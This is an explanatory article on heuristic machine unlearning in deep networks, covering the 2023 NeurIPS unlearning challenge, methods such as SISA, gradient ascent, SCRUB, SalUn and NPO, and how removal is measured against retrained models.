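# Heuristic unlearning in deep networks: how it is tested and whether it removes data

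## What is heuristic unlearning, and what is it meant to achieve?

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data from a trained model. The aim is for the model to behave as if it had never been trained on those data. Heuristic unlearning alters the trained network directly, which takes far less computation than training a new one but provides no proof of how much of the data's effect remains. Researchers also call it inexact or empirical unlearning.

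In 2023, a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, posed a concrete version of the problem. In the scenario described in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (Pedregosa and Triantafillou, 2023), a network has learned to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then ask for their data to be deleted. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the network was a ResNet-18, a standard, modest-sized image classifier, and it sorted faces into ten age groups. The organizers marked about 2 percent of the training photographs for removal, always including either all of a person's photographs or none. Contestants wrote code to remove the influence of those photographs from the trained network, and 1,121 teams took part.

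Erasing the image files does not change the network. A network consists of weights, the numbers that determine its output. During training, a program runs a batch of photographs through the network, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeats this with the next batch. The age predictor went through its training data thirty times in this way. After that it could run without the photographs, and each photograph's contribution was in the weights, mixed with the contributions of all the others.

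The obvious remedy is to train again from scratch without the photographs. This is practical for a ResNet-18, and the organizers did it hundreds of times to have something to compare the entries with. Training a large model costs far more. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on computing in 2024 for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. No company would repeat such a run for each deletion request. Sometimes retraining is not possible at all. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), points out that in federated learning the data may never leave their owners, so the developer may have nothing to retrain on.

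### The standard of comparison

The *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* contains the rest of the training data. The *original model* is trained on both sets, while the *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning method modifies the original model to produce the *unlearned model*. The closer the unlearned model is to the retrained model, the better the method has worked.

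This goal is different from making the network fail on the forget set. In the competition, the retrained age predictor still put 85.6 percent of the forget-set faces in the right age group, because it had learned what ages look like from other people's faces. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that unlearning should remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. That may be almost nothing for an ordinary photograph, but it is nearly everything for a picture of a cat mislabeled "chair", since a network would be very unlikely to give that answer without having trained on that picture.

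Retraining, however, does not always produce the same model. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both, so the same procedure on the same data ends in different weights if the seed changes. A difference between one unlearned model and one retrained model may therefore come from the seed alone. For this reason, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defined success over many runs: training on the forget set and then unlearning it should produce the same distribution of models as training without it.

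The most common formal version relaxes "the same" to "nearly the same". It borrows its form from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person in its data. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning method. Then U is *(ε,δ)-unlearning* if, for every set R of possible weights,

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

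Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

For any property that a model's weights might have, the chance that retraining yields a model with that property is at most e^ε times the chance that unlearning does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same holds with the two exchanged. Suppose δ is zero and a fair coin toss decides whether an observer receives an unlearned or a retrained model. If ε is 0.1, the best possible test identifies the source correctly at most 52.5 percent of the time. If ε is 3, that limit rises to about 95 percent, which is weak protection.

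In the version of the definition that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues quote, the inequalities must hold for every dataset and every forget set. The competition organizers' version, which they call the weaker notion, fixes one dataset and one forget set. A low ε under that version therefore gives no guarantee for the next batch of deletion requests.

### Exact unlearning

When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is *exact*. Retraining from scratch is exact by definition. Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the amount of retraining needed.

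The developer splits the training data at random into S equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate network on each. The networks classify a new input by voting. Each example affects only one network, so deleting it requires retraining only that network, on roughly 1/S of the data. The developer also adds the data within each shard in stages, which is called slicing, and stores the weights before each stage. Retraining can then restart from the last weights stored before the deleted example was added. For a single request, slicing makes retraining the shard at most 1.5 times as fast on average.

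The savings shrink as requests accumulate, because each new deletion is likely to fall in a shard that the earlier ones had spared. For a batch of K deletions spread at random over N examples, Bourtoule and colleagues derive the expected number of examples to retrain on:

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a given shard contains none of the K deleted points. With 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining on 5 percent of the data. Twenty deletions require retraining on 64 percent on average, and sixty on 95 percent, which saves little over retraining from scratch. The experiments also showed no advantage once deletions exceeded about three times the number of shards. Bourtoule and colleagues considered this range wide enough for practice, citing evidence that real requests concern about a millionth of a dataset. A forget set of 2 percent, as in the competition,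 would affect every shard if it were scattered at random.

Sharding also lowers accuracy, since each network learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was faster than full retraining by a factor of 4.63 on a set of shopping records and 2.45 on photographs of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, the speed-up for 39 deletions was only 1.36-fold, and the share of images with the right label among the network's five best guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting each network from one already trained on public images made the loss much smaller. It was under one point by the same measure on the smaller CIFAR-100 set with ten shards, but SISA then doesn't cover the public images. Hayes and colleagues doubt that any of this carries over to today's expensive models, where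 just running a whole ensemble for every query could cost too much.

### Why most methods carry no known ε

The alternative is to keep a single network and calculate how the forget set affected it. This is manageable for simple models such as logistic regression, where the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is convex. Plotted against the weights, the loss forms a bowl, and training ends near the bottom wherever it starts. Removing one example changes the bowl's shape slightly, and one can estimate where the new bottom lies.

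A deep network's loss is not convex. It has many low points, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues stress that training is also cumulative. An example in an early batch changes the weights that every later update starts from, so part of its influence passes through the updates that other examples cause, and nobody has an efficient function for separating that part out.

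Influence functions, the best-known attempt, use the second derivatives of the loss to estimate how the weights would change if one training example counted for less. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) reviews their record in deep networks and reports that the estimates can be fragile, that they depend on the numerical solver, and that they approximate a nearby solution tied to the original model rather than the retrained model.

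If the influence of the data can't be calculated, the influence that remains after an attempt to remove it generally can't be either. Certified unlearning, a separate branch, does prove a bound, but most methods for deep networks have some ε that nobody can derive, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge in their competition report. Researchers have mostly accepted this lack of a known ε. In the dissertation *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) says researchers prefer approximate methods because they need less computation and preserve accuracy.

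### Three aims

Hayes and colleagues list three goals for an unlearning method that most work in the field shares. First, the unlearned model should resemble the retrained one, which is the criterion for removal. Second, it should perform about as well as it did before unlearning. This property is usually called *utility* and measured as accuracy on retained and test data. Third, unlearning should be more efficient than retraining, which the competition enforced with a time limit of roughly a fifth of the retraining time.

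Heuristic unlearning aims to remove the influence of the forget set, preserve the model's utility and use less compute than retraining. Any two of these aims are easy to achieve together. Retraining achieves the first two but saves no compute. Pedregosa and Triantafillou note that adding a large amount of random noise to the weights takes little compute and destroys the traces of the forget set, but also destroys much else that the network had learned. The competition's baseline method trained the original model a little further on the retain set, in the hope that the network would forget the rest. This was quick and did the network little harm, but the resulting model still classified 93.6 percent of the forget set correctly, eight percentage points more than the retrained model. How much of one aim to give up for another depends on the use. Hayes and colleagues remark that more computation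 may be justified where a privacy leak would be serious.

### Membership inference

Removal is harder to measure than computing time or accuracy. The usual test comes from privacy research and is called a *membership inference attack*. It uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in the training data. Such an inference can itself be harmful. If a model for dosing a drug was trained on the records of patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

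Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built the first attack of this kind on classifiers. Models often respond differently to examples they trained on, commonly because they have fitted them too closely, and the attack exploits this difference. The attacker cannot look inside the target model, but can train several imitations of it, called *shadow models*, on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, they can use its outputs to train a second classifier to tell training records from others. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target model's output on the record in question. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack reached median accuracies of 94 and 74 percent.

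Later attacks replaced the second classifier with a statistical test. The best known is LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), which *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still treats as the main benchmark among attacks that use shadow models. These attacks test whether a model trained on an example. To test unlearning, they must instead distinguish a model that trained on the example and then unlearned it from one that never used it. If the best possible attack does no better than guessing, the unlearned and retrained models are alike. The failure of a poor attack is only weak evidence that they are alike, a point Hayes and colleagues make against much of the earlier literature.

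### What people want to remove

The original motive was privacy. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model may still hold traces of data that its owner has deleted everywhere else. A second use is repair, when a developer discovers that some training data were mislabeled, out of date or planted by an attacker, and wants to remove their effect. Bourtoule and colleagues left planted data out of their work because dealing with it only requires undoing the damage to accuracy, and exact unlearning is far stricter than that. A third use, which has grown with language models, is to remove the influence of copyrighted books, private information and material under disputed licenses from models trained on them.

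The retraining definition fits some of these uses better than others. A person who asks for erasure supplies a complete forget set, but a developer cleaning up bad data may have found only some of it. Matching a model retrained without that part would leave in the effect of the rest. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues therefore propose calling the removal of listed examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of everything the examples represent, including training data that nobody has listed. The two are the same when the list is complete.

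Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a specified set of data, judged against a model retrained without it. They would use other names for the many projects that make a language model refuse dangerous questions or stop discussing a subject. In their example, a request to "forget Stephen King" might cover the facts of his life, the text of his novels or other people's discussion of the film versions. Somebody has to decide which of these is meant and turn that decision into a list of documents before retraining can provide a standard.

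## How do the methods change a trained network?

Most heuristic methods both *erase* and *repair*. Erasing changes the original model's weights to weaken the influence of the forget set, and repairing trains the model on retained data to recover the accuracy lost by erasing. Triantafillou and colleagues saw this pattern in most entries to the 2023 competition, and older methods fit it too. Some methods run the two steps one after the other, while others combine them in one loss. The steps can overlap because training on the retain set, the usual repair, also erases a little, since a network's fit to data it no longer trains on tends to decay.

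The formulas use w for the network's weights and ℓ for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label, so it is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. L_r(w) is the average of ℓ over the retain set, and L_f(w) is its average over the forget set. The methods start from the original model's weights, w_o.

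### Further training on the retain set

*Fine-tuning*, the competition's baseline, minimizes the retain loss L_r(w) for a few more passes through the data. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they train on something new. But the retain data is hardly new to the network. The competition's age predictor already classified 98.98 percent of its training images correctly, so the retain loss was close to its minimum and reducing it further would change the weights little. The loss also has no term for the forget set. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that fine-tuning may preserve utility but fails to forget. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* that even when accuracy falls and a network can no longer perform a task, information about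 the data can remain in its weights.

*ℓ1-sparse* unlearning gives fine-tuning a way to erase. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, add a penalty on the size of the weights and minimize

L_r(w) + γ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with equal force. The retain loss pulls back, but only on weights that the retained data need, so a weight that mattered mainly for the forget set should shrink.

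The theoretical support for this is indirect. Jia and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights that shrinks as more weights are fixed at zero, but their proof covers gradient ascent on a single example, not fine-tuning with a penalty. The rest of the evidence is experimental. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a constant penalty gave a test accuracy of 87.3 percent, against 94.4 for retraining. Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when the penalty started strong and steadily decreased, a schedule that does most of the erasing in the early passes and leaves most of the repair to later ones.

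Jia and colleagues also tried deleting small weights before unlearning. This helped when the choice of weights depended little on the forget set. It did not help with iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between training and deleting and usually gives the most accurate sparse networks. That training includes the forget set, which therefore influences which weights are kept.

### Raising the loss on the forget set

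*Gradient ascent* uses only the forget set and runs training backwards. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent moves them the other way, by the rule

w ← w + η∇L_f(w)

where ∇L_f is the gradient, the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. It needs very little computation, about 2 percent of the time for retraining in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jia and colleagues. Its trouble lies in the shape of the loss, which a small example makes clear.

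A network with two classes can compute a single score z, the logit, and turn it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the right class. The slope of the loss, −log p, with respect to z is −(1 − p), so gradient ascent pushes z down with a force of 1 − p. This force grows as forgetting lowers p. A network that has fitted the example well might start at p = 0.99, where the force is 0.01. The force rises to 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

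Suppose, for simplicity, that each step lowers z by this amount. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.5 then takes a little over 100 steps, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 takes only about six more. If a retrained model would give the right class a probability of 0.85, because it has learned from similar examples, the process passes that value only about seven steps before it reaches 0.5. The method has no built-in reason to stop there, because −log p has no maximum and the loss doesn't depend on the retrained model. The person running the method has to choose the number of steps, and a small error in that choice has a large effect.

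Unlearning an example too aggressively reduces the network's accuracy and also makes the example stand out, because the network does unusually badly on it compared with examples it has never seen. Golatkar and colleagues call this the "Streisand effect", after the way an attempt to hide something can draw attention to it.

Gradient ascent's other weakness is that its update rule uses no retained data. As *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) notes, nothing in the procedure therefore protects useful information. The network uses the same weights for the retained data and the data to be forgotten, so a change that spoils its output on one photograph of a dog usually affects its output on other photographs of dogs.

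*NegGrad+* adds the missing protection. Kurmanji and colleagues proposed it as a stronger baseline than gradient ascent alone, and Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, write its loss as

α L_r(w) − (1 − α) L_f(w)

Minimizing this lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. With α at 1 the method is fine-tuning, and with α at 0 it is gradient ascent. For values in between, the retain term penalizes any change that worsens performance on the retain set. But the forget term has no lower bound, so a network with enough capacity can keep reducing the total indefinitely by giving the forget-set labels ever smaller probabilities.

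The forget term can get very little weight. When Triantafillou and colleagues tuned NegGrad+ on the age predictor, the best of the three values they tried for α was the largest, 0.99999, which gives the forget term a weight of 0.00001. The method needed only a single pass.

### Moving away from the original model

*SCRUB*, also from Kurmanji and colleagues, uses the same idea as NegGrad+ but measures change against the original model's outputs. It adapts distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In SCRUB, the teacher is the original model with its weights frozen, and the student starts as a copy of it. Training keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's on the retain set and pushes them away from the teacher's on the forget set.

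The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For an input x and classes c,

d(x; w) = Σ_c p_o(c|x) log [p_o(c|x) / p_w(c|x)]

where p_o gives the teacher's probabilities and p_w the student's. With N_r retained and N_f forgotten examples, SCRUB minimizes

(α/N_r) Σ_retain d(x; w) + (γ/N_r) Σ_retain ℓ(w; x, y) − (1/N_f) Σ_forget d(x; w)

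The first two terms, weighted by the constants α and γ, repair the model by keeping the student close to the teacher's outputs and the true labels y. The last term erases the forget set without using its labels, so SCRUB moves the student away from the original model's answers whether they were right or wrong.

Kurmanji and colleagues found this loss hard to minimize directly because its terms interfere with one another and the loss oscillates. They therefore alternate between a pass through the forget set to increase the distance and a pass through the retain set to reduce it. After a few rounds, they drop the forget-set passes and finish with extra passes through the retain set to restore any lost accuracy.

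SCRUB is designed to end with a high error on the forget set. That suits the removal of mislabeled data, but when the goal is privacy, it risks the Streisand effect. Kurmanji and colleagues' remedy, *rewinding*, is one of the few attempts to find a stopping point without training a comparison model. They save the weights after every pass. At the end, they measure the network's error on a separate validation set with the same make-up as the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, for example, so does the validation set. The network never trained on the validation images, so they use its error on them to estimate the error a retrained model would make on the forget set. They then restore the saved version whose forget-set error is closest to that estimate.

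The estimate is good only if unlearning hasn't damaged the network's general ability to recognize cats. If it has, the validation error is too high and rewinding stops too late. The target is also a single average for the whole forget set, so individual images can still have large errors.

### Training on wrong labels

Instead of pushing the network away from the right answer, a developer can train it towards another one. *Random labeling* gives each forget-set example a random label y′ and fine-tunes on the result. With a retain term for repair, the loss is

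average over the forget set of ℓ(w; x, y′) + α L_r(w)

Implementations differ slightly. Alon and Dar mix the relabeled examples with the retain set and draw y′ from all the classes, so with ten classes about one example in ten keeps its true label. In the competition report, Triantafillou and colleagues train first on the relabeled forget set and then on the retain set, which separates the erase and repair steps.

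Unlike the gradient ascent loss, the random-label loss has a minimum, but a network that reaches it confidently gives each forgotten example its random label, whereas a retrained model would get most ordinary examples right. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) apply this criticism to both random labels and gradient ascent. They argue that the forget-set images come from the same distribution as all the others, so a network cannot learn to be wrong about them and stay right about the rest. Such methods are unstable and need small steps and early stopping.

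AMUN (adversarial machine unlearning) tries to imitate a model retrained without the forget set. If the forget set is random, the retrained model should treat it like test images, usually labeling them correctly but with less confidence than images it trained on. AMUN therefore tries to lower the network's confidence on the forget set without changing its answers. It uses adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network labels incorrectly.

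For each forget-set image, AMUN runs a standard search for such an alteration within a very small limit. If the search fails, AMUN doubles the limit and tries again until the network's prediction changes. It then pairs the altered image with the wrong label the network gave it. AMUN fine-tunes the network on these pairs, the retain set, and the forget set with its correct labels. If the retain set is no longer available, it fine-tunes without it.

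The network now has to fit two almost identical images with different labels. Its decision boundary, the line between one answer and the other, must pass through the narrow gap between them, and its confidence on the original image drops. Because the gap is so small, the rest of the boundary can stay where it is. The wrong label also does less harm than a random one, since the network already predicted that label for the altered image. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a network for 20 passes on the altered images alone, all mislabeled, and it remained noticeably accurate on test images. Other ways of choosing the images or the wrong labels did more damage.

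The reasoning behind AMUN depends on the forget set being a random sample. Test images are a poor guide to how a retrained model would treat a batch of mislabeled pictures, or pictures of a person who looks like nobody else in the data. AMUN also adjusts the confidence of the network's outputs while continuing to train on the forget set, which gives no reason to expect that it removes traces of that set from the weights.

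### Restricting which weights change

Another way to protect utility is to leave part of the network alone. *SalUn* (saliency unlearning) restricts random labeling to the weights that seem most relevant to the forget set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, compute the gradient of the forget loss at the original weights and mark each weight whose gradient is at least as large as a threshold:

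m = 1 if |∇L_f(w_o)| ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

They set the threshold at the median, which selects half of the weights. Training with random labels and a retain term then changes only those weights. The same mask works with gradient ascent, fine-tuning or influence updates.

Fan and colleagues designed SalUn because existing methods were erratic. Settings that worked when the forget set was 10 percent of the data often failed at 50 percent, and small changes to a method's tuning parameters could alter its results considerably. A mask limits the damage a badly tuned step can do. But the gradient measures how strongly the forget loss would respond if a weight changed now, not how much the forget set contributed to that weight during training, so a weight with a small gradient may still hold some of that contribution.

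The layer-based methods are cruder. *CF-k* (catastrophic forgetting-k) fine-tunes the k layers nearest the output on the retain set and freezes the rest. *EU-k* (exact unlearning-k) freezes the same layers but resets the last k to random values before training them. If k includes every layer, CF-k becomes ordinary fine-tuning and EU-k becomes retraining from scratch. Hayes and colleagues point out that for any smaller k, EU-k is inexact despite its name, because the frozen layers were trained on the forget set and may still hold what they memorized. EU-k does erase the last k layers completely, unlike CF-k.

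### Calculating the new weights

The methods so far change the weights step by step, with the aim of ending close to the weights of a retrained model. Influence-function and Fisher methods are attempts to calculate those weights directly.

Suppose that the retain loss is quadratic, a perfect bowl. With one weight it has the form ½b(w − w_r)², where w_r is the lowest point, the weight that retraining would find, and b is the curvature. The slope at the current weight is b(w − w_r). Dividing it by b gives the distance to the bottom, and subtracting that distance lands exactly on w_r. With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix B of second derivatives, called the Hessian, and the rule becomes the *Newton update*:

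w_u = w_o − B⁻¹∇L_r(w_o)

Golatkar and colleagues prove that this step removes all information about the forget set when the loss is quadratic and training has converged. *Influence unlearning*, in the version of Jia and colleagues, estimates how the minimum would shift if the forget set's weight in the average loss fell to zero. The resulting formula is nearly the same, but it uses the Hessian of the full training loss in place of B.

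A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries, too many to compute in practice. Jia and colleagues replace it with an approximation built from first derivatives, which takes about 8 percent as much computation as retraining but introduces a parameter the user must tune. Fan and colleagues found that the results varied widely with the value of this parameter. A more basic problem is that a deep network's loss is not bowl-shaped, so even an exact calculation would give the wrong weights.

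Golatkar and colleagues therefore add noise to cover the error. For a single weight, with training runs that share a random seed, their bound on the information that remains reduces to

(gap)² / 2σ²

where the gap is the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Halving the gap cuts the bound to a quarter, and so does doubling the noise. Since heavy noise ruins a network, *Fisher forgetting* tries to put it where it does least harm. It uses the Fisher information matrix, computed on the retain set, to estimate how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, and it adds more noise where the retained data are less sensitive.

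Fisher forgetting has no separate repair step, so it relies entirely on the choice of noise to preserve utility. Golatkar and colleagues found that forgetting more always reduced accuracy. The method also saves little or no time. Jia and colleagues found that it took about 90 percent as long as retraining, and Kurmanji and colleagues found it slower than retraining.

### The leading competition entries of 2023

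The competitors were less concerned with theory. Triantafillou and colleagues describe seven of the eight highest-ranked entries. They left out the other because they could not reproduce its results. All seven combine an erase step with a repair step, mostly using familiar techniques. In the table, "pass" means one run through the data, and "copy" means distillation from the original model.

| Entry | Erase | Repair |
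|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | Pull the forget-set outputs towards equal probability for all age groups, then make eight passes to push them away from the retain-set outputs | Train on the retain set after each of the eight passes |
| Kookmin | Reset the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients under the NegGrad+ loss | Train on the retain set, with the other convolutional weights changing at a tenth of the rate |
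| Seif | Add strong random noise to the convolutional weights | Make four passes on the retain set, with most emphasis on the commonest age group |
| Sebastian | Reset the 99% of weights that are smallest in size | Train on the retain set while matching the original model's level of uncertainty |
| Amnesiacs | Reset the first and last layers | Copy outputs on held-out images, then train and copy on the retain set |
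| Sun | Reset the last layer, then repeatedly add noise to randomly chosen layers | Train the noisy layers on the retain set, then the whole network |
| Forget | Reset randomly chosen layers, over several cycles | Copy outputs on retained images in each cycle |

Convolutional weights, which detect local patterns in an image, make up most of a ResNet.

Sebastian is the most drastic method. Triantafillou and colleagues describe it as pruning 99 percent of the weights, but in their detailed account, it gives those weights new starting values and trains them again. Only the largest 1 percent, roughly 110,000 of 11 million, keep their learned values. This is close to retraining from scratch, and the results are consistent with that: Sebastian had the best forgetting score and lost the most utility.

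Most of these entries make no use of the forget set. They damage the network with little or no targeting, then train it on the retain set and rely on it not relearning the forgotten faces. This explains why resets and noise did well, though they would be a clumsy way to remove one particular photograph. They may also have helped by making the resulting models vary. A good unlearning method should reproduce the variety among retrained models as well as their average. The organizers ran each entry 512 times from the same original model, so the variety had to come from the method. Six of the seven entries supply it by resetting weights or adding noise. Fanchuan does neither, and Triantafillou and colleagues found that starting from a single original model made its score too low.

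The methods use conflicting rules to choose which weights to change. SalUn changes the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, Kookmin resets those with the smallest gradients under a loss that covers both the forget and retain sets, and Sebastian selects weights by size, without using gradients. All three gave usable results on the same network, which suggests that none of these rules reliably locates the forget set's influence.

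When the repair step copies the original model, it can bring back some of what the network was meant to forget. The original model was trained on the forget set, so its outputs on other people's faces may reflect what it learned there. SCRUB, Amnesiacs and Forget all have this risk. Repairing with true labels alone avoids it, but labels contain less information, so the repair may take longer.

### Losses for language models

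A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its loss on a passage is the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. This is also a cross-entropy loss, so several of the methods carry over directly. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) applies gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB to language models, and calls gradient ascent arguably the most popular heuristic in machine unlearning. It also tests a method that fine-tunes with added noise, which is one of the attempts at a formal guarantee.

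The loss that language-model researchers call *gradient difference* is NegGrad+ under another name:

λL_r(w) − L_f(w)

For language models, the retain set is usually a sample of other text, because retraining on the whole corpus would take too much compute. Training on this sample protects only what it covers. The forget term still has no lower limit, and minimizing it too far can reduce the model's output to repetition or nonsense.

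*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) changes the forget term so that the push fades. It comes from preference tuning, in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answers and puts the forget set in their place. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

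(2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a factor

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the factor are both 1, so the two methods begin with the same update. As the passage becomes less probable, r falls towards zero, which makes the factor fall towards zero too.

In the two-class example, gradient ascent pushed with a force of 0.01 at p = 0.99, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. With β set to 1, NPO's forces at the same points are 0.01, 0.34 and 0.02. NPO's force rises and then falls toward zero as p drops, and how soon this happens depends on β. Suppose the probability of every token in a 100-token passage has dropped by a tenth, making the whole passage about 38,000 times less probable. NPO's scaling factor is then almost zero with β at 1, but still about 0.5 with β at 0.1. As β approaches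 zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

NPO's forget term does not protect other text, so developers usually add a retain loss as the repair step. The term's push weakens as the model moves away from the original, but this does not solve the stopping problem. The push weakens in the same way for a unique private record as for a well-known proverb that a retrained model would have learned from many other documents.

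## How is removal measured against a retrained model?

Researchers use different tests to measure how closely an unlearned model resembles a retrained one. In 2023, Pedregosa and Triantafillou complained that some papers reported accuracy on the forget set, others the distance to a retrained model, and others the error rate of a membership inference attack, so nobody could compare the methods directly. The tests also differ in strictness, so an unlearned model that passes one may fail another badly.

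An example with made-up numbers shows where they differ. Suppose a network has two classes, and a tester shows it an image from the forget set. The network gives the right class a probability p, which the tester converts back to the logit:

φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 when p is 0.5, about 2 when p is 0.88 and about −2 when p is 0.12. Researchers use this scale because it brings the outputs of many models closer to a bell curve.

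The tester retrains many models with different random seeds, and their logits on the image follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image is hard, and these models, which never trained on it, get it right half the time. The logits of many unlearned models follow N(2,1), and those models get the image right 98 percent of the time. The method has *undershot*, meaning it has changed the output less than retraining would. On a second image, the retrained models again follow N(0,1), but the unlearned models follow N(−2,1) and almost always get it wrong, so the method has *overshot*. A good test should reveal both failures.

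### Distance between weights

The most literal comparison takes the difference between each weight of the unlearned model and the corresponding weight of a retrained model, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Hayes and colleagues object that nobody knows how small this distance should be. They also point out that networks can compute the same function with very different weights. A tiny network with two hidden units might compute

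f(x) = 2g(3x) + 5g(x)

where g is the function that each unit applies to its input. Exchanging the two units gives 5g(x) + 2g(3x), which is the same function. But the list of weights has changed from (3, 1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5, 2), a distance of 5.1. Larger networks allow vastly more such exchanges. Random seeds add to the problem, since two models retrained on identical data can also end far apart.

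Golatkar and colleagues proposed comparing the distribution of weights over many unlearned models with the distribution over many retrained ones. This accounts for differences caused by random seeds, but estimating a distribution over millions of weights would take far too many models.

Most tests therefore compare outputs. If two groups of models give different outputs, their weights must differ too. But two groups can agree on every image the tester tries and still differ elsewhere.

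### Accuracy on the forget set

The *accuracy gap* is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call it arguably the most common measure in the literature, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) still describes comparing accuracy against a retrained model as common practice for classifiers. Computing the gap requires little more than one retrained model.

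In the example, the unlearned models get the first image right 97.7 percent of the time and the second 2.3 percent of the time, for an average of 50 percent. The retrained models get each image right 50 percent of the time. The gaps in average accuracy and average logit are both zero because undershooting on one image cancels overshooting on the other.

Triantafillou and colleagues found something similar with real methods, several of which had comparable accuracy gaps but very different scores on the team's own stricter measure. Fan and colleagues average the gaps on the forget, retain and test sets, which brings utility into the measure, but small gaps on two sets can mask a large gap on the third.

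*Designing to Forget* (2026) makes the related criticism that two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. It proposes comparing the unlearned model's predictions with a retrained model's, image by image. This is an improvement, but retrained models also disagree with one another. On the first image of the example, two retrained models give different labels half the time. An unlearned model, which is nearly always right, also differs from a retrained one half the time, so comparing labels between pairs of models would not reveal the failure. To detect it, the tester has to know how outputs are distributed among retrained models and among unlearned models.

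### Relearning time

Another test trains the unlearned model on the forget set again and counts how many passes it needs to relearn those data. If it needs far fewer than a model that was never trained on them, some of their influence probably remained. This test can detect influence that doesn't show in the model's outputs. For instance, a method might change only the last layer, so that the network gives different answers while its earlier layers still hold most of the information needed to recover the old ones.

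The result is hard to interpret, however, because it depends on the training settings and gives one number for the whole forget set, so errors on different images can cancel. A network damaged by unlearning may also relearn the forget set slowly because it learns everything slowly.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* criticizes earlier studies for timing relearning in seconds, which offers little insight into how the network learns. It proposes the relearning convergence delay instead, which uses the way relearning converges to measure the risk that the data can be recovered. As the title indicates, the paper also aims to maximize this delay. That suits a developer who wants the data to be hard to recover, but it departs from the retraining standard, which also counts it as an error when a model relearns the data more slowly than a retrained model would.

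### Population tests

Testers use membership inference attacks to look for differences that averages hide. A *population test* uses one decision rule for all images. Hayes and colleagues took their baseline from Kurmanji and colleagues because it did best among the population tests they tried. It needs no shadow models. The tester collects the unlearned model's losses on the forget set and on an equal number of unseen test images, then trains a simple classifier on half of these losses to separate forgotten images from unseen ones and tests it on the other half. If the classifier's accuracy is no better than 50 percent, the unlearned model appears to treat the two kinds of image alike.

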